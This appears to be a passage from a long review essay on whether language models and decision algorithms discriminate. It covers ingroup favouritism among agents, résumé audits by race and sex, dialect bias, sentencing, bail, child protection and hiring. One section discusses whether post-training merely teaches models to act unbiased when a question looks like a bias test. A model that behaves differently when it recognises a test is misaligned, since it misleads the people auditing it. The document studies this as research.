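The three most recent models in the table hardly favoured anyone when they played with copies of themselves. GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. But after reading a log in which each group had favoured itself, it favoured its own group by 5.6 points. That figure was 0.2 when the log contained only Astra's own past choices and 5.0 when it contained only the choices of others. Astra looked impartial in live play because every copy began with an even split, so the copies never saw anything else.

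Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved like Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards outsiders but mostly did not copy favouritism towards its own side, so a model need not imitate whatever it sees. The experiment does not show which part of Opus's training caused this difference.

An impartial model may therefore become biased when it works with a biased group. For example, a firm might add a program like Astra to a hiring team and let it read years of notes in which managers passed over outsiders. Chen did not test hiring, but a program that copied the decisions in those notes would reproduce the firm's preferences even though no one had trained it to.

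Other results are more reassuring. When a member of the agent's own group had been stingy towards it and an outsider had been generous, all but the four smallest of the 15 OpenAI models favoured the outsider. When one member of a group cheated, the agents stopped giving points to the cheater but treated the rest of the group much as before. The agents judged individuals less by their group when they had information about the individual. In the hiring game they had no such information, because every applicant was new.

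The wording of the task also affected the results. Plainer instructions eliminated the effect of shared history on GPT-4.1-mini, but nine stronger models showed the effect under every wording. The evidence that observed behaviour drives favouritism is therefore firmer for those nine models than for the small ones.

### When the outsiders are human

A division between machines and people would matter more than one between Blue and Gold. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) assigned 64 agents, all running on the small model GPT-4o-mini, to groups. Each agent chose from 13 ways of dividing points between two others and could not keep any for itself. In one version, the seventh option gave each recipient 12 points, and the fourth gave the first recipient 15 and the second 9.

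The agents' average choice was close to the seventh option when both recipients came from the same group, but close to the fourth when the first recipient was from their own group and the second was from another group of agents. This favouritism disappeared when the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human.

The bias came back when the researchers made the agents doubt that the others were human. Wang and colleagues infer that training taught the model to treat people fairly, but that it applies this norm only when it believes it is dealing with a person. If so, a program that treats job applicants fairly might treat one worse after mistaking that applicant's message for another program's. The experiment used one small, old model, and newer models may behave differently. Its task also let agents give without losing anything themselves, and Chen found that labels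 affected the same model less when giving left the agent with less.

### Whether language models can test the claim

Dietrich's claim is about machines with no evolutionary past, but language models learn from the writing of people who have one. If a model favours the Blue group, it may be imitating human loyalty. Wang and colleagues had every agent play a schoolchild with a name, hobbies and a personality. One agent's stated reason for an extreme choice was to support its classmate, but it could have produced that reason to fit its role, without feeling any loyalty to the class.

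Models' training data probably also includes descriptions of the experiments. Tajfel's study is in many textbooks, and a model that recognises the set-up could produce the famous result because it is the expected one. Yechiam and Tarabeih warn that scientific papers about human biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies in this way, though their own experiments concerned money. In one of Chen's checks, deleting a sentence from the free task that reminded agents they would receive nothing either way cut the share of decisions in which GPT-4.1-mini gave everything to one side from more than half to a quarter. This fits the same suspicion, because a settled preference for one's own group should not depend so much on a reminder.

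Training text can change how a model treats groups. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) reports that models trained further on tweets by American partisans took on the biases in those tweets. Some critics, including Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg, whom Chen cites, argue that researchers cannot tell whether behaviour in a society of language models emerged there or came from the training data.

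A language model that favours its own group does not refute Dietrich, because its favouritism may have come from people. One that splits everything evenly does not confirm his view either. GPT-6 Astra may be even-handed because its developers trained it to be, and its training data included as much human writing as that of its more partial predecessors. These experiments are still useful for learning how existing machines behave.

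The hiring game comes closer to testing the claim, because its explanation does not depend on human text. The simple learner that sticks with a village until someone fails was not trained on any text, has no evolutionary history and does not compete with other learners. It still gives one village every job in a class 39% of the time. This pattern requires only that the learner can sort people by a label, is rewarded for success, and gets no information about the people it turns away.

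Machines can also lose the advantage of having no evolved prejudice by learning more prejudice than people do. In the hiring game, people and models had the same evidence about the same invented villages, but most models learned to discriminate more than the human players did, even though the humans brought evolved minds to the game.

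## Do current language models discriminate by race and sex?

Experiments with invented groups can't show how a model treats women or Black applicants, because its training text contains a lot about both. Researchers have therefore repeated on language models the experiments that economists use on employers, in which résumés differ only in the name. A language model has no race of its own to favour, so if it prefers white names, it acquired that preference in training.

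### What employers did

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent 4,870 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002, usually four to an employer. Half had distinctively white names, such as Emily Walsh, and half had distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65% of the white-named applicants and 6.45% of the Black-named ones, a gap of 3.20 percentage points. An extra year of work experience raised the chance of a callback by about 0.4 points, so a white name helped as much as about eight more years of experience.

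Better credentials did not close the gap. The stronger résumés, which listed things like certificates and foreign languages, raised the callback rate by 2.29 percentage points for white names and 0.51 points for Black names. The increase for Black names could be due to chance.

Kline and colleagues ran their much larger experiment nearly two decades later, on entry-level jobs at 108 of the biggest American companies. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days, and a Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. This gap was about 9% of the contact rate for Black names, compared with 50% in the earlier study. A fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

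Men and women had almost exactly the same chance of a reply on average, because some companies favoured men, others favoured women, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

### Fourteen models

Gao and colleagues took their names from the lists used in both of these experiments. In GPT-3.5-turbo, the only 2023 model in their audit, they found a gap of 2.12 points, almost the same as the average of 2.1 that Kline and colleagues report for large employers. Gao and colleagues describe the model's gap as larger than the human one, but they put the human gap at 1.6 points rather than 2.1.

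GPT-3.5-turbo's resemblance to large American employers is partly a coincidence. The model accepted 91% of applicants, so the two-point gap between white-named and Black-named applicants made little difference to anyone's chance of acceptance, but it rejected Black-named applicants about a quarter more often. It also favoured men by 1.92 points, while the large employers favoured neither sex on average, so it was not just reproducing how American companies hire.

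None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, though two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested, and the other four showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues also tested 12 of the later models on sex, and ten favoured women. The table gives some of the results, and a plus sign means the model favoured white or male names. The last column, calculated from the published counts, is the share of pairs in which the Black-named and white-named candidates got different answers.

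| Model | Race gap (points) | Sex gap (points) | Pairs split by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) | 7.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |

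GPT-5.4-mini has the smallest gap in the table, but it changed its answer with the name more often than GPT-3.5-turbo did. In 871 pairs only the white-named candidate got a yes, and in 904 only the Black-named one did, so the two nearly cancelled out, much as the companies that favoured men and those that favoured women did. Gemma 4 leaned significantly towards Black names but gave both members of a pair the same answer more often than any other model in the audit, so it did better than GPT-5.4-mini by the standard of equal treatment.

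Some of the split decisions may have been caused by random variation in the model's answers rather than by the names. Gao and colleagues used the setting that makes a model's output least random and treated each answer as repeatable, but hosted models can give different answers to the same question even at that setting.

The audit's results may not generalise as widely as its size suggests. Each model answered with one word, whereas an employer would probably ask for a score or an explanation. The researchers also switched off the hidden reasoning that the GPT-5 models can do before they answer. Many of the models are the small, cheap versions of their families, and the evidence for a change since 2023 depends on a comparison with a single old model. The lists of names come from famous studies of discrimination that were probably in the models' training data, so a newer model might recognise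 the test.

### A test with reasoning switched on

Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, tested two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, with their reasoning left on. They used 572 real CVs without names, for 11 jobs from fitness instructor to finance director. They added one line to the top of each CV that either gave a name or stated the person's sex, ethnicity or region of origin. The models graded each CV on seven criteria, such as skills and experience, and the researchers combined the grades into a score out of 100.

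Neither model showed a significant effect of sex, ethnicity or origin on its scores. The largest average difference between groups was a third of a point.

The scores also varied from run to run on an unchanged CV. The researchers ran the original CVs seven times and averaged the scores to find the best five candidates for each job. A single run of GPT-6.1 Sol left out 18% of those candidates on average, and a single run of GPT-6 Luna left out 30%. Swapping the demographic line changed the shortlists by about as much as running the model again.

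That randomness makes small biases hard to see. The team also tested JEV, a "decision model" that returns probabilities without writing any text and hardly varies from run to run. It gave CVs labelled Black 0.20 points more than CVs labelled white, a significant difference. The test would miss a bias of that size in GPT-6 Luna. But a bias that small would rarely decide who gets an interview, and the randomness in GPT-6 Luna's scores is a much bigger risk to applicants.

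The names in this test are a weak point, since GPT-6 Luna generated them and the researchers used only two for each group.

### Choosing between two people

Most of these tests present one candidate at a time. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* that a model can pass such tests and still hold stereotypes that appear when it has to compare people. They tested eight models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4, which did very well on standard tests of prejudice. For example, when asked who had done something wrong in a story that didn't contain the answer, GPT-4 correctly replied 98% of the time that there was not enough information.

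Bai and colleagues borrowed the idea behind the Implicit Association Test. They gave a model a list of words and told it to write one of two group labels after each. When GPT-4 had to choose between "white" and "black" for 16 words, it gave "white" to all eight pleasant ones and "black" to all eight unpleasant ones. They scored each answer as

bias = (share of the first group's words that fit its stereotype) + (share of the second group's words that fit its stereotype) − 1

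The bias score is 1 when every word a model sorts fits the stereotype and 0 when the words are evenly mixed. In one test, GPT-4 sorted 14 school subjects between boys and girls. It gave the boys five sciences and two humanities, and the girls the reverse, so its score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. Across the eight models, 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested appeared.

The result for "black" may overstate racial bias, because the word also describes moods and bad days, and a model could pair it with "tragic" for reasons unrelated to race. Replacing "black" with African names gave a smaller effect, which is probably closer to the model's actual bias against Black people.

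A second test examined GPT-4's decisions. The model wrote short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then had to recommend one for a post as an executive and the other for a post as a secretary. It tended to recommend the white candidate as the executive. When it assigned two workshops to a married couple, Julia and Ben, it tended to have Julia lead the one on weddings and Ben the one on management. GPT-4 showed less bias when the researchers asked yes-or-no questions about one person at a time. Gao and colleagues used that kind of question, so their audit may underestimate the bias that appears when a model ranks candidates against each other.

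More recent models also show a preference when they have to choose, but not always the traditional one. Rozado (2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. The models had to choose between a man and a woman in situations such as a promotion, a mortgage application or a place at university. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the sexes swapped, so neither sex had the better applications overall.

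The models chose the woman 56.4% of the time when the documents stated each person's sex, and 54.1% when only first names hinted at it. For unwelcome outcomes such as a layoff or an eviction, they chose the man 51.3% of the time. Ethnicity had a tiny effect, with white candidates chosen slightly less often for good outcomes, and this effect disappeared when only names indicated ethnicity.

The order of the candidates mattered as much as their sex. The models picked whoever came first 57.2% of the time. Like the reruns of the GPT-6 models, this preference is arbitrary but not prejudiced, and it is easy to fix by asking again with the order reversed. Language models generated Rozado's documents, and real applications may contain clues that those documents lacked.

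The models Rozado tested favoured women, while those tested by Bai and colleagues gave women the less prestigious roles. These findings are compatible because Rozado asked which person deserved a single benefit, whereas Bai and colleagues asked how to divide two different roles between people. A recruiter can admire a woman's application and still think she is best suited to being a secretary. But the two studies tested mostly different models, so it is unclear how far the stereotypes found in the older models persist in the newer ones.

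### Dialect

People reveal their background in how they write as well as in their names. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the same content in African American English and in standard American English. For example, "he be working" in one version might be "he is usually working" in the other. The texts never mentioned race.

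The models linked African American English with words such as "lazy" and "stupid" when asked to describe the writers, but those trained on human feedback were mostly complimentary when asked directly about Black people. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, they convicted 68.7% of the speakers of African American English and 62.1% of the others. In imaginary murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the speakers of African American English and 22.8% of the others.

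Those models are now old, but Tonneau and colleagues showed in a newer experiment that a result for one signal of race may not hold for another. The test of the GPT-6 models used only names and explicit labels, so its reassuring result does not extend to an applicant whose cover letter is in African American English.

### Loans, patients and prison sentences

Companies increasingly use models as agents that act for them, and a model that answers questions fairly might still act unfairly. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) set out to test this in *AgentFairBench*, using 7,909 decisions that Llama 3.1 8B and three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) made about job applicants, loans and patients. The name on each file suggested a man or a woman who was white, Black or Hispanic.

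The team varied how much the model did before deciding. It could answer at once, reason first, imagine a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or ask for more information. Calling these models "agents" overstates what they did, because every test was a single request. No model carried out an action, and one that asked for more information never received any.

An early draft of the study reported substantial disparities, which turned out to be a statistical mistake. The researchers had measured the distance between the highest and lowest of six scores, one for each group, and compared it with the difference between two runs of the same file. Six random numbers spread out more than two do. If scores vary randomly in the usual bell-shaped way with standard deviation σ, the average distances are

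six scores: 2.534σ  two scores: 1.128σ

so the ratio is about 2.25 even when the names have no effect at all. The draft had found a ratio of 2.4.

After the correction, the names still had a consistent effect in four of the 34 combinations of model, task and procedure. All four involved hiring, and in each the white men scored lowest, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. No significant effect remained for loans or patients, and more elaborate procedures did not generally increase the differences.

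In one of the four, Claude Sonnet advanced 50% of the white men and 65% of the Black women. American regulators treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's as a warning sign, and the white men's rate was 77% of the Black women's. But each rate comes from 24 files tested twice, so the difference is seven decisions out of 48.

An employer who sees such a gap might tell the model not to discriminate. Morla and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and Marks, who found that these instructions reduced bias in simplified experiments but stopped working when the prompt included realistic detail. If this holds generally, a company's instructions could work in simplified tests and then fail in actual use.

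Results were much worse in criminal sentencing. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) took 1,100 Chinese judgments and changed one irrelevant detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or wealth, the judge's age, or whether the court broadcast the trial. The models then set prison terms for the resulting 177,100 versions.

About five of the 96 changes would look significant at the 5% level by chance alone, so the researchers counted a model as biased only if it had more significant results than chance could easily explain. Fourteen of 15 models met this standard. When a defendant's sex mattered, the models were generally more lenient towards women, and when household registration mattered, they tended to be harsher towards people from the countryside. Studies of human decisions had found the same patterns.

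Newer models were no less biased than older ones. Models whose prison sentences were closer to those the courts gave were more biased, as one would expect if they had learned the courts' biases along with their rules. None was very close, with an average error of over five years. Most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not reason before answering, so current models might do better.

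These results make it harder to attribute newer models' preference for women to developers' corrections, because the direction of a bias does not show where it came from. Favouring women in hiring departs from what large employers do on average, but leniency towards women in sentencing matches what people already do.

### What post-training may have changed

Gao and colleagues suspect that post-training explains why the bias in hiring changed direction. Suppose a model has learned from its training text to associate Black names with unpleasant words, and developers then train it with raters who mark down prejudiced answers. This could weaken the association itself, removing the bias wherever it might have had an effect, or it could teach the model only to be careful when a question looks like a test of prejudice.

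Training on human ratings could also make a model overcorrect. Suppose a model has to decide whether to invite an applicant who is suitable with probability p. Raters deduct one point for inviting an unsuitable person, one for rejecting a suitable white applicant and two for rejecting a suitable Black applicant, because the last mistake looks worst to them. On average, the model loses 1 − p points by inviting an applicant, p points by rejecting a white applicant and 2p points by rejecting a Black applicant. It therefore does best if it invites white applicants when p is above 1/2 and Black applicants when p is above 1/3. An applicant with a 40% chance of being suitable would then get an interview only with a Black name, even though no rater wanted to favour anyone.

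If post-training removed the bias, tests using names, dialects and forced choices should show no difference between groups. If it hid the bias, recognisable tests of bias should show none, while indirect tests should still show the old stereotypes, as Bai and colleagues found in GPT-4. If it overcorrected, the gaps should run in the opposite direction, as they do in Llama 3.1 8B. Test results for the GPT-6 models fit removal best so far, but they are noisy and cover few kinds of evidence. A single model could also combine these outcomes, with the old stereotypes in some tasks and a reversed preference in others.

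The best way to find the cause would be to audit the same model before and after post-training. Hofmann and colleagues made a similar comparison between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback. The later model was more positive about Black people when asked directly, but its judgments of African American English were no better. This supports the idea that post-training hides bias rather than removing it, at least for models of that period, although the two models may have differed in other ways. Meta has published versions of Llama 3.1 8B from before and after post-training, so researchers could run the résumé audit on both.

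Gao and colleagues report that models favouring Black names also tend to favour women, which is indirect evidence that one kind of training may have caused both preferences. Across their 13 models with both figures, the correlation between the race and sex gaps is about 0.3, but it is close to zero without GPT-3.5-turbo. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest preference for women but no significant preference by race, and Llama 3.1 8B had the largest preference for Black names but only a modest one for women.

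The text that models learn from may also have changed. Rozado suggests that newer models might pick up a preference from writing about the need to correct injustice, or from training data that earlier models wrote, but did not test either idea. Model size could also matter. Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released a few months after the 8B model, had a race gap of only 0.16 points.

### Why a reversed bias is not neutral

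In Gao and colleagues' audit of Llama 3.1 8B, only the Black-named candidate got a yes in 2,183 pairs, and only the white-named candidate did in 1,460. The two candidates in each of these pairs had the same qualifications. A model that favours Black names is still using race, and the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids American employers to discriminate against people of any race.

People who think fairness includes making up for past discrimination might welcome the reversal, though a deliberate policy to do that would have a stated purpose and size that people could debate. The preference in these models ranges from zero to three points depending on which product an employer buys, and a new version can change it without anyone deciding to. It also helps people with distinctively Black names, who are only some of those who face discrimination.

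A hiring program's bias against white applicants would not reliably offset employers' prejudice against Black applicants. If one firm's recruiters reject ten Black applicants because of their race and another firm's program rejects ten white applicants because of theirs, the totals are equal, but all twenty people have been treated unfairly.

A model that prefers Black names may not select more Black applicants. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) removed the names from about 10,000 real applications and had several models score them. GPT-4o scored 77% of Asian applicants, 69% of white applicants and 66% of Black applicants at or above its median. The researchers had an interest in the result because they work for Eightfold, which sells a hiring program that did better in the same comparison. Their figures only compare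 outcomes, and the differences may reflect experience, earlier discrimination, or the model's prejudice against certain schools and past employers.

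## Do machines treat people more equally than human decision makers do?

A résumé audit can show that a language model favours some names, but not whether the recruiter it replaces would have been worse. That requires comparing people and machines on the same real decisions, which researchers have done in courts, child protection offices, recruitment and lending. Which is fairer depends on the measure of fairness, since the measures can conflict, and on whether the machine makes the decision or only advises the person who does.

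### Defendants whose behaviour nobody saw

A bail judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Under New York law, judges were supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict that risk from the current charge and criminal record, without using race. Their data covered 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013.

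Some of the judges' decisions look like plain mistakes. Judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm rated in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released missed court.

Comparing the algorithm with the judges across all cases is difficult because nobody knows how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, a problem Arnold and colleagues also faced. The judge may also have seen something that isn't in the file. Suppose gang tattoos are a sign of risk, and judges jail every young defendant who has one. The young defendants they release will mostly behave well, so an algorithm without data on tattoos will wrongly rate young defendants in general as safe.

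Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing strict judges with lenient ones who see similar defendants. They took the people whom the most lenient fifth of judges had released and had the algorithm choose more of them to jail, starting with the riskiest. These people's behaviour after release was on record, so the researchers didn't have to guess it. Stricter judges jailed 13 percentage points more of their defendants than the lenient judges did and had 18.7% fewer missed court dates. The algorithm could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only 6.3 percentage points more than the lenient judges.

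Replacing the judges completely would also free some people they had jailed. The researchers assumed these people would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. On that assumption, an algorithm that released 73.6% of defendants, as the judges did, would reduce missed court dates by 24.7%. Or it could keep missed court dates at the judges' level and cut the share of defendants in jail from 26.4% to 15.4%.

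The researchers then tried the most pessimistic assumption, that everyone the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court. The algorithm still reduced missed court dates by about 14%, or the number of people in jail by about 19%. Most of its advantage came from jailing risky people whom judges had released, which does not rely on guesses. The gains were similar, though smaller, in a national dataset of 151,461 people charged with felonies.

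### Race and bail

The algorithm's decisions were more accurate than the judges', but they did not lower the minority share of the jail population. When the algorithm released the same share of defendants as the judges did, 90.1% of the people it jailed were Black, Hispanic or from another minority, compared with 88.9% of those the judges jailed.

Kleinberg and colleagues could prevent that increase with almost no additional missed court dates. They ranked white, Black and Hispanic defendants separately and had the algorithm stop jailing Black and Hispanic defendants once it had jailed as many of each as the judges had. Stricter limits reduced the minority share below the judges' level and still led to fewer missed court dates than the judges' decisions did. But these versions give up equal treatment, because once the algorithm reaches its limit for Black defendants, it may release a Black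 defendant and jail a white one who is less likely to miss court.

An algorithm can also jail far fewer minority defendants even if their share of those jailed doesn't fall. Of every 1,000 defendants, the judges jailed 264, about 235 of them from minorities. The algorithm that kept missed court dates constant would jail 154. Even if all 154 were from minorities, it would jail about a third fewer minority defendants than the judges did.

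Arnold and colleagues reached a less favourable result with a similar algorithm and many of the same cases. Their algorithm predicted new arrests as well as missed court dates, so differences in policing could affect it more. When they set it to release 73% of defendants, as the judges did, it recommended release for white defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for Black defendants. The judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants, a gap of 7.2 points.

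Some of each gap reflects differences in how defendants would behave if released. Among defendants who would behave the same way, the algorithm's gap is the 8 points described earlier. In a companion study of the judges, the same economists attributed about two-thirds of the racial gap, or a little under 5 points, to unequal treatment of such defendants. By this measure the judges were fairer than the algorithm.

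The algorithm's 8 points are an average over two kinds of defendant. The published estimates imply roughly these release rates:

| What the defendant would do if released | White defendants released | Black defendants released |
|---|---|---|
| Attend court and avoid arrest | 85% | 83% |
| Miss court or face a new arrest | 65% | 49% |

About 39% of all defendants are in the second row, so the average gap is

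0.61 × 2.5 + 0.39 × 16.5 ≈ 8 points

where 2.5 and 16.5 are the gaps in the two rows before rounding. The algorithm therefore treats harmless defendants of both races almost equally. Its inequality lies mostly in the mistaken leniency that white defendants receive more often. Someone who mainly worries about jailing harmless people might find this acceptable, but it fails a standard that requires equal error rates in both directions.

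### Recommendations and blame

Neither of these algorithms decided a real case. The simulations assume that a court would always follow the algorithm, but in practice courts give judges a risk score and let them decide. In a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, which Kleinberg and colleagues describe, judges who received guidelines based on predicted risk made decisions closer to those guidelines but did not always follow them.

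Advice can change decisions even when it contains no new information. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2025) examines bail decisions in Kentucky, where court officers told judges whether a checklist rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring them to post money, but it didn't change how risk was calculated.

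Before the law, judges released about 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants on these terms. The share then rose by about 15 percentage points. Part of the increase may have occurred because the law also required judges to consider the risk rating, which they had previously used in only about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% among defendants near the border between moderate and high risk.

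Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a judge frees someone who then commits a crime, the judge can say the decision followed state policy. The data fit this explanation, but they don't include the judges' reasons.

The recommendation also depended on a political choice about where to set the limit for leniency. Defendants scored from 0 to 24 on the checklist, and the law recommended leniency for scores below 14, which covered about 90% of cases. Legislators would have had to set the limit at about 4 to match what judges were already doing, and an even lower limit could have made the same checklist stricter than the judges.

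Judges can also respond to the same recommendation differently for Black and white defendants, which an audit of the checklist alone would miss. An earlier paper on the same reform, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), found that judges overrode the recommendation more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white ones.

### Which children to investigate

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screeners decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have used a program that estimates the risk that a court will remove the child from home within two years if the county investigates. It gives a score from 1 to 20 and does not use race. For most families with a score above 17, the county investigates unless a supervisor approves a decision not to.

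*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared 79,725 reports from before and after the change. Before it, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. The program reduced this gap by 3.3 points, or just under a third. Among high-risk reports, it reduced the gap by 6 points, or about two-thirds. The racial gap in removals from home within three months fell by about half.

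Those figures measure equal outcomes. The gap also narrowed when Rittenhouse and colleagues compared children with the same potential for future maltreatment, from roughly 9 or 10 points to 6 or 7. Mistakes became less common for both races:

| Share of reports | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No investigation, but foster care within six months | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
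| Investigation that confirmed no allegation | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

The program therefore seems to have improved decisions for both groups, but it narrowed the racial gap in only one type of error. The gap in fruitless investigations fell from 3.1 to 2.4 points, while the gap in missed cases stayed at 1.5.

A comparison of this kind could reflect other changes in the county. To check their result on removals, the researchers compared reports of neglect with reports of abuse, which the law always required the county to investigate. The gap in removals narrowed more for neglect than for abuse, as expected if the program was responsible, but the statistical evidence for this difference was fairly weak. The overall gap in investigations also widened again in later years, although the improvement among high-risk reports lasted. Two of the three researchers helped design the program,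 so they have an interest in its success.

The screeners may have kept the program from widening the racial gap in investigations. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues calculated in 2022 that following the program alone would have produced a 20-point gap between the investigation rates of Black and white children. The screeners' actual decisions, made with the program's help, produced a 9-point gap. Rittenhouse and colleagues call this calculation purely theoretical, because the county never meant the program to work without people. Together, the two studies still suggest that screeners treated Black and white children slightly more equally with the program than without it, and much more equally than the program alone would have.

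Other changes are less likely to distort the results of a randomised trial. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports one from Northampton County that covered 4,752 children's referrals over 14 months. Supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual records. With the score, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, but changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell.

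Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps in decisions or outcomes, but this does not show that it made decisions more equal. An earlier randomised trial by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills did find smaller racial gaps in contact with child protection services, though only 4% of the children involved were Black.

### Interviews scored twice

Hiring allows a more direct comparison because a person and a program can score the same candidate independently. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised real technology jobs in the United States and collected 1,019 recorded interviews. Four professional recruiters watched or listened to the recordings, and a widely used commercial program scored transcripts of the same answers. Both used the same criteria, such as communication and problem solving.

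The researchers then compared the candidates in the top quarter of each set of scores. Underrepresented minorities here are mainly Black and Hispanic applicants.

| | Share of candidates | Recruiters' top 25% | Program's top 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 41% | 37.1% | 51.9% |
| Underrepresented minorities | 32% | 30.3% | 37.4% |

The program chose many more women and minority candidates than the recruiters did, but its outcomes were no more equal, because the recruiters' shortlist was closer to the mix of people who applied. Women were about 15% less likely than men to reach the recruiters' shortlist and about 55% more likely to reach the program's. If the women gave no better answers than the men, the program was less fair than the recruiters.

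The best evidence that the program's scores reflected real ability comes from the candidates' careers. A year later, Avery and colleagues found LinkedIn profiles for about 80% of the candidates. Those whose program score was one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' scores. When the researchers used both scores together, the recruiters' scores added almost nothing to the prediction.

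Neither score predicted much, though. The program's score explained about 2% of the variation in who found a new job or role. Finding one also depends on other employers, who may discriminate, and does not show how well someone would have done the advertised job. The program's scores predicted this outcome about as well for women as for men, but a woman and a man with the same score may still have had different prospects. Comparing the outcomes of women and men with the same score would show whether the program overrated women.

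The recruiters made several kinds of error unrelated to race or sex. Their scores for later answers closely followed their score for the first, with correlations above 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for the program. Their average scores also changed with the time of day, and scores from late in the day predicted careers less well.

The program read only the words, while the recruiters heard voices and, in many cases, saw faces. A recruiter who read anonymous transcripts might also have rated women higher. Avery and colleagues did not test this, so they can't separate the effect of using a machine from the effect of hiding who is speaking.

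### Applicants who never got a score

A fair score cannot help applicants who drop out before the interview. Avery and colleagues randomly assigned applicants to different next steps. Of those asked only to confirm their interest, 85% continued, compared with 68% of those asked to do a live online interview and 40% of those asked to do a recorded one. Men and women were equally likely to confirm their interest, but women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview.

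Suppose an employer invites 100 women and 100 men to recorded interviews. About 37 women and 42 men would finish, and at the rates in the study, the program's shortlist, its top quarter, would contain about 12 women and 9 men. But about 63 women would have dropped out without anyone considering their answers.

Recording the interviews seems to have put applicants off more than AI scoring did. Completion was only 3 percentage points lower among applicants told that AI would score their interview than among those told that people would, and the difference could be due to chance. In a separate survey of 606 people with suitable skills, those who imagined a recorded interview considered it less fair than a live one and thought the employer had invited more competitors. An employer could therefore keep the program and return to live interviews, but it would lose much of the saving in staff time.

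### Recruiters who used a machine's suggestions

At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, a program produced less balanced lists of candidates than human recruiters did. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) examines 58,765 vacancies at the portal, where recruiters search a database of CVs and contact possible candidates. Since 2023 the program has suggested 100 people for each vacancy, but recruiters can ignore its list. Neither the suggestions nor the search results show names, photographs or sex.

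The study divided the selection rate for women in the database by the rate for men, so 1 means equal outcomes. The ratio was 0.70 for the program's top suggestions, 0.81 for recruiters who skipped the suggestions, and 0.85 for recruiters who looked at them. The program may have learned its preference for men from earlier recruiters, who could see names and photographs.

Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together produce the fairest lists. But recruiters chose when to use the AI's suggestions, often according to the industry or the difficulty of the vacancy. The program made a list for every vacancy, which allows a rough check of whether this choice affected the result. Its top suggestions scored 0.71 for the vacancies where recruiters looked at them, which implies about 0.68 for the rest. It was therefore probably easier to make a balanced list for the first group of vacancies,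 and this could account for most of the 0.04 difference between the two groups of recruiters.

The ratios also compare everyone in the database, not only people qualified for each job. If many of the vacancies were for electricians, recruiters would contact more men even if they judged every electrician fairly. So 0.81 is hard to interpret as a measure of prejudice. This matters less when comparing the program's list with the recruiters', as long as both cover similar vacancies.

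Recruiters who skipped the suggestions made more balanced choices as they looked more closely. The ratio was 0.69 for the CVs they opened and 0.81 for the people they contacted. This fits the idea that care reduces bias, though recruiters may have deliberately added women when choosing whom to contact.

### Loans

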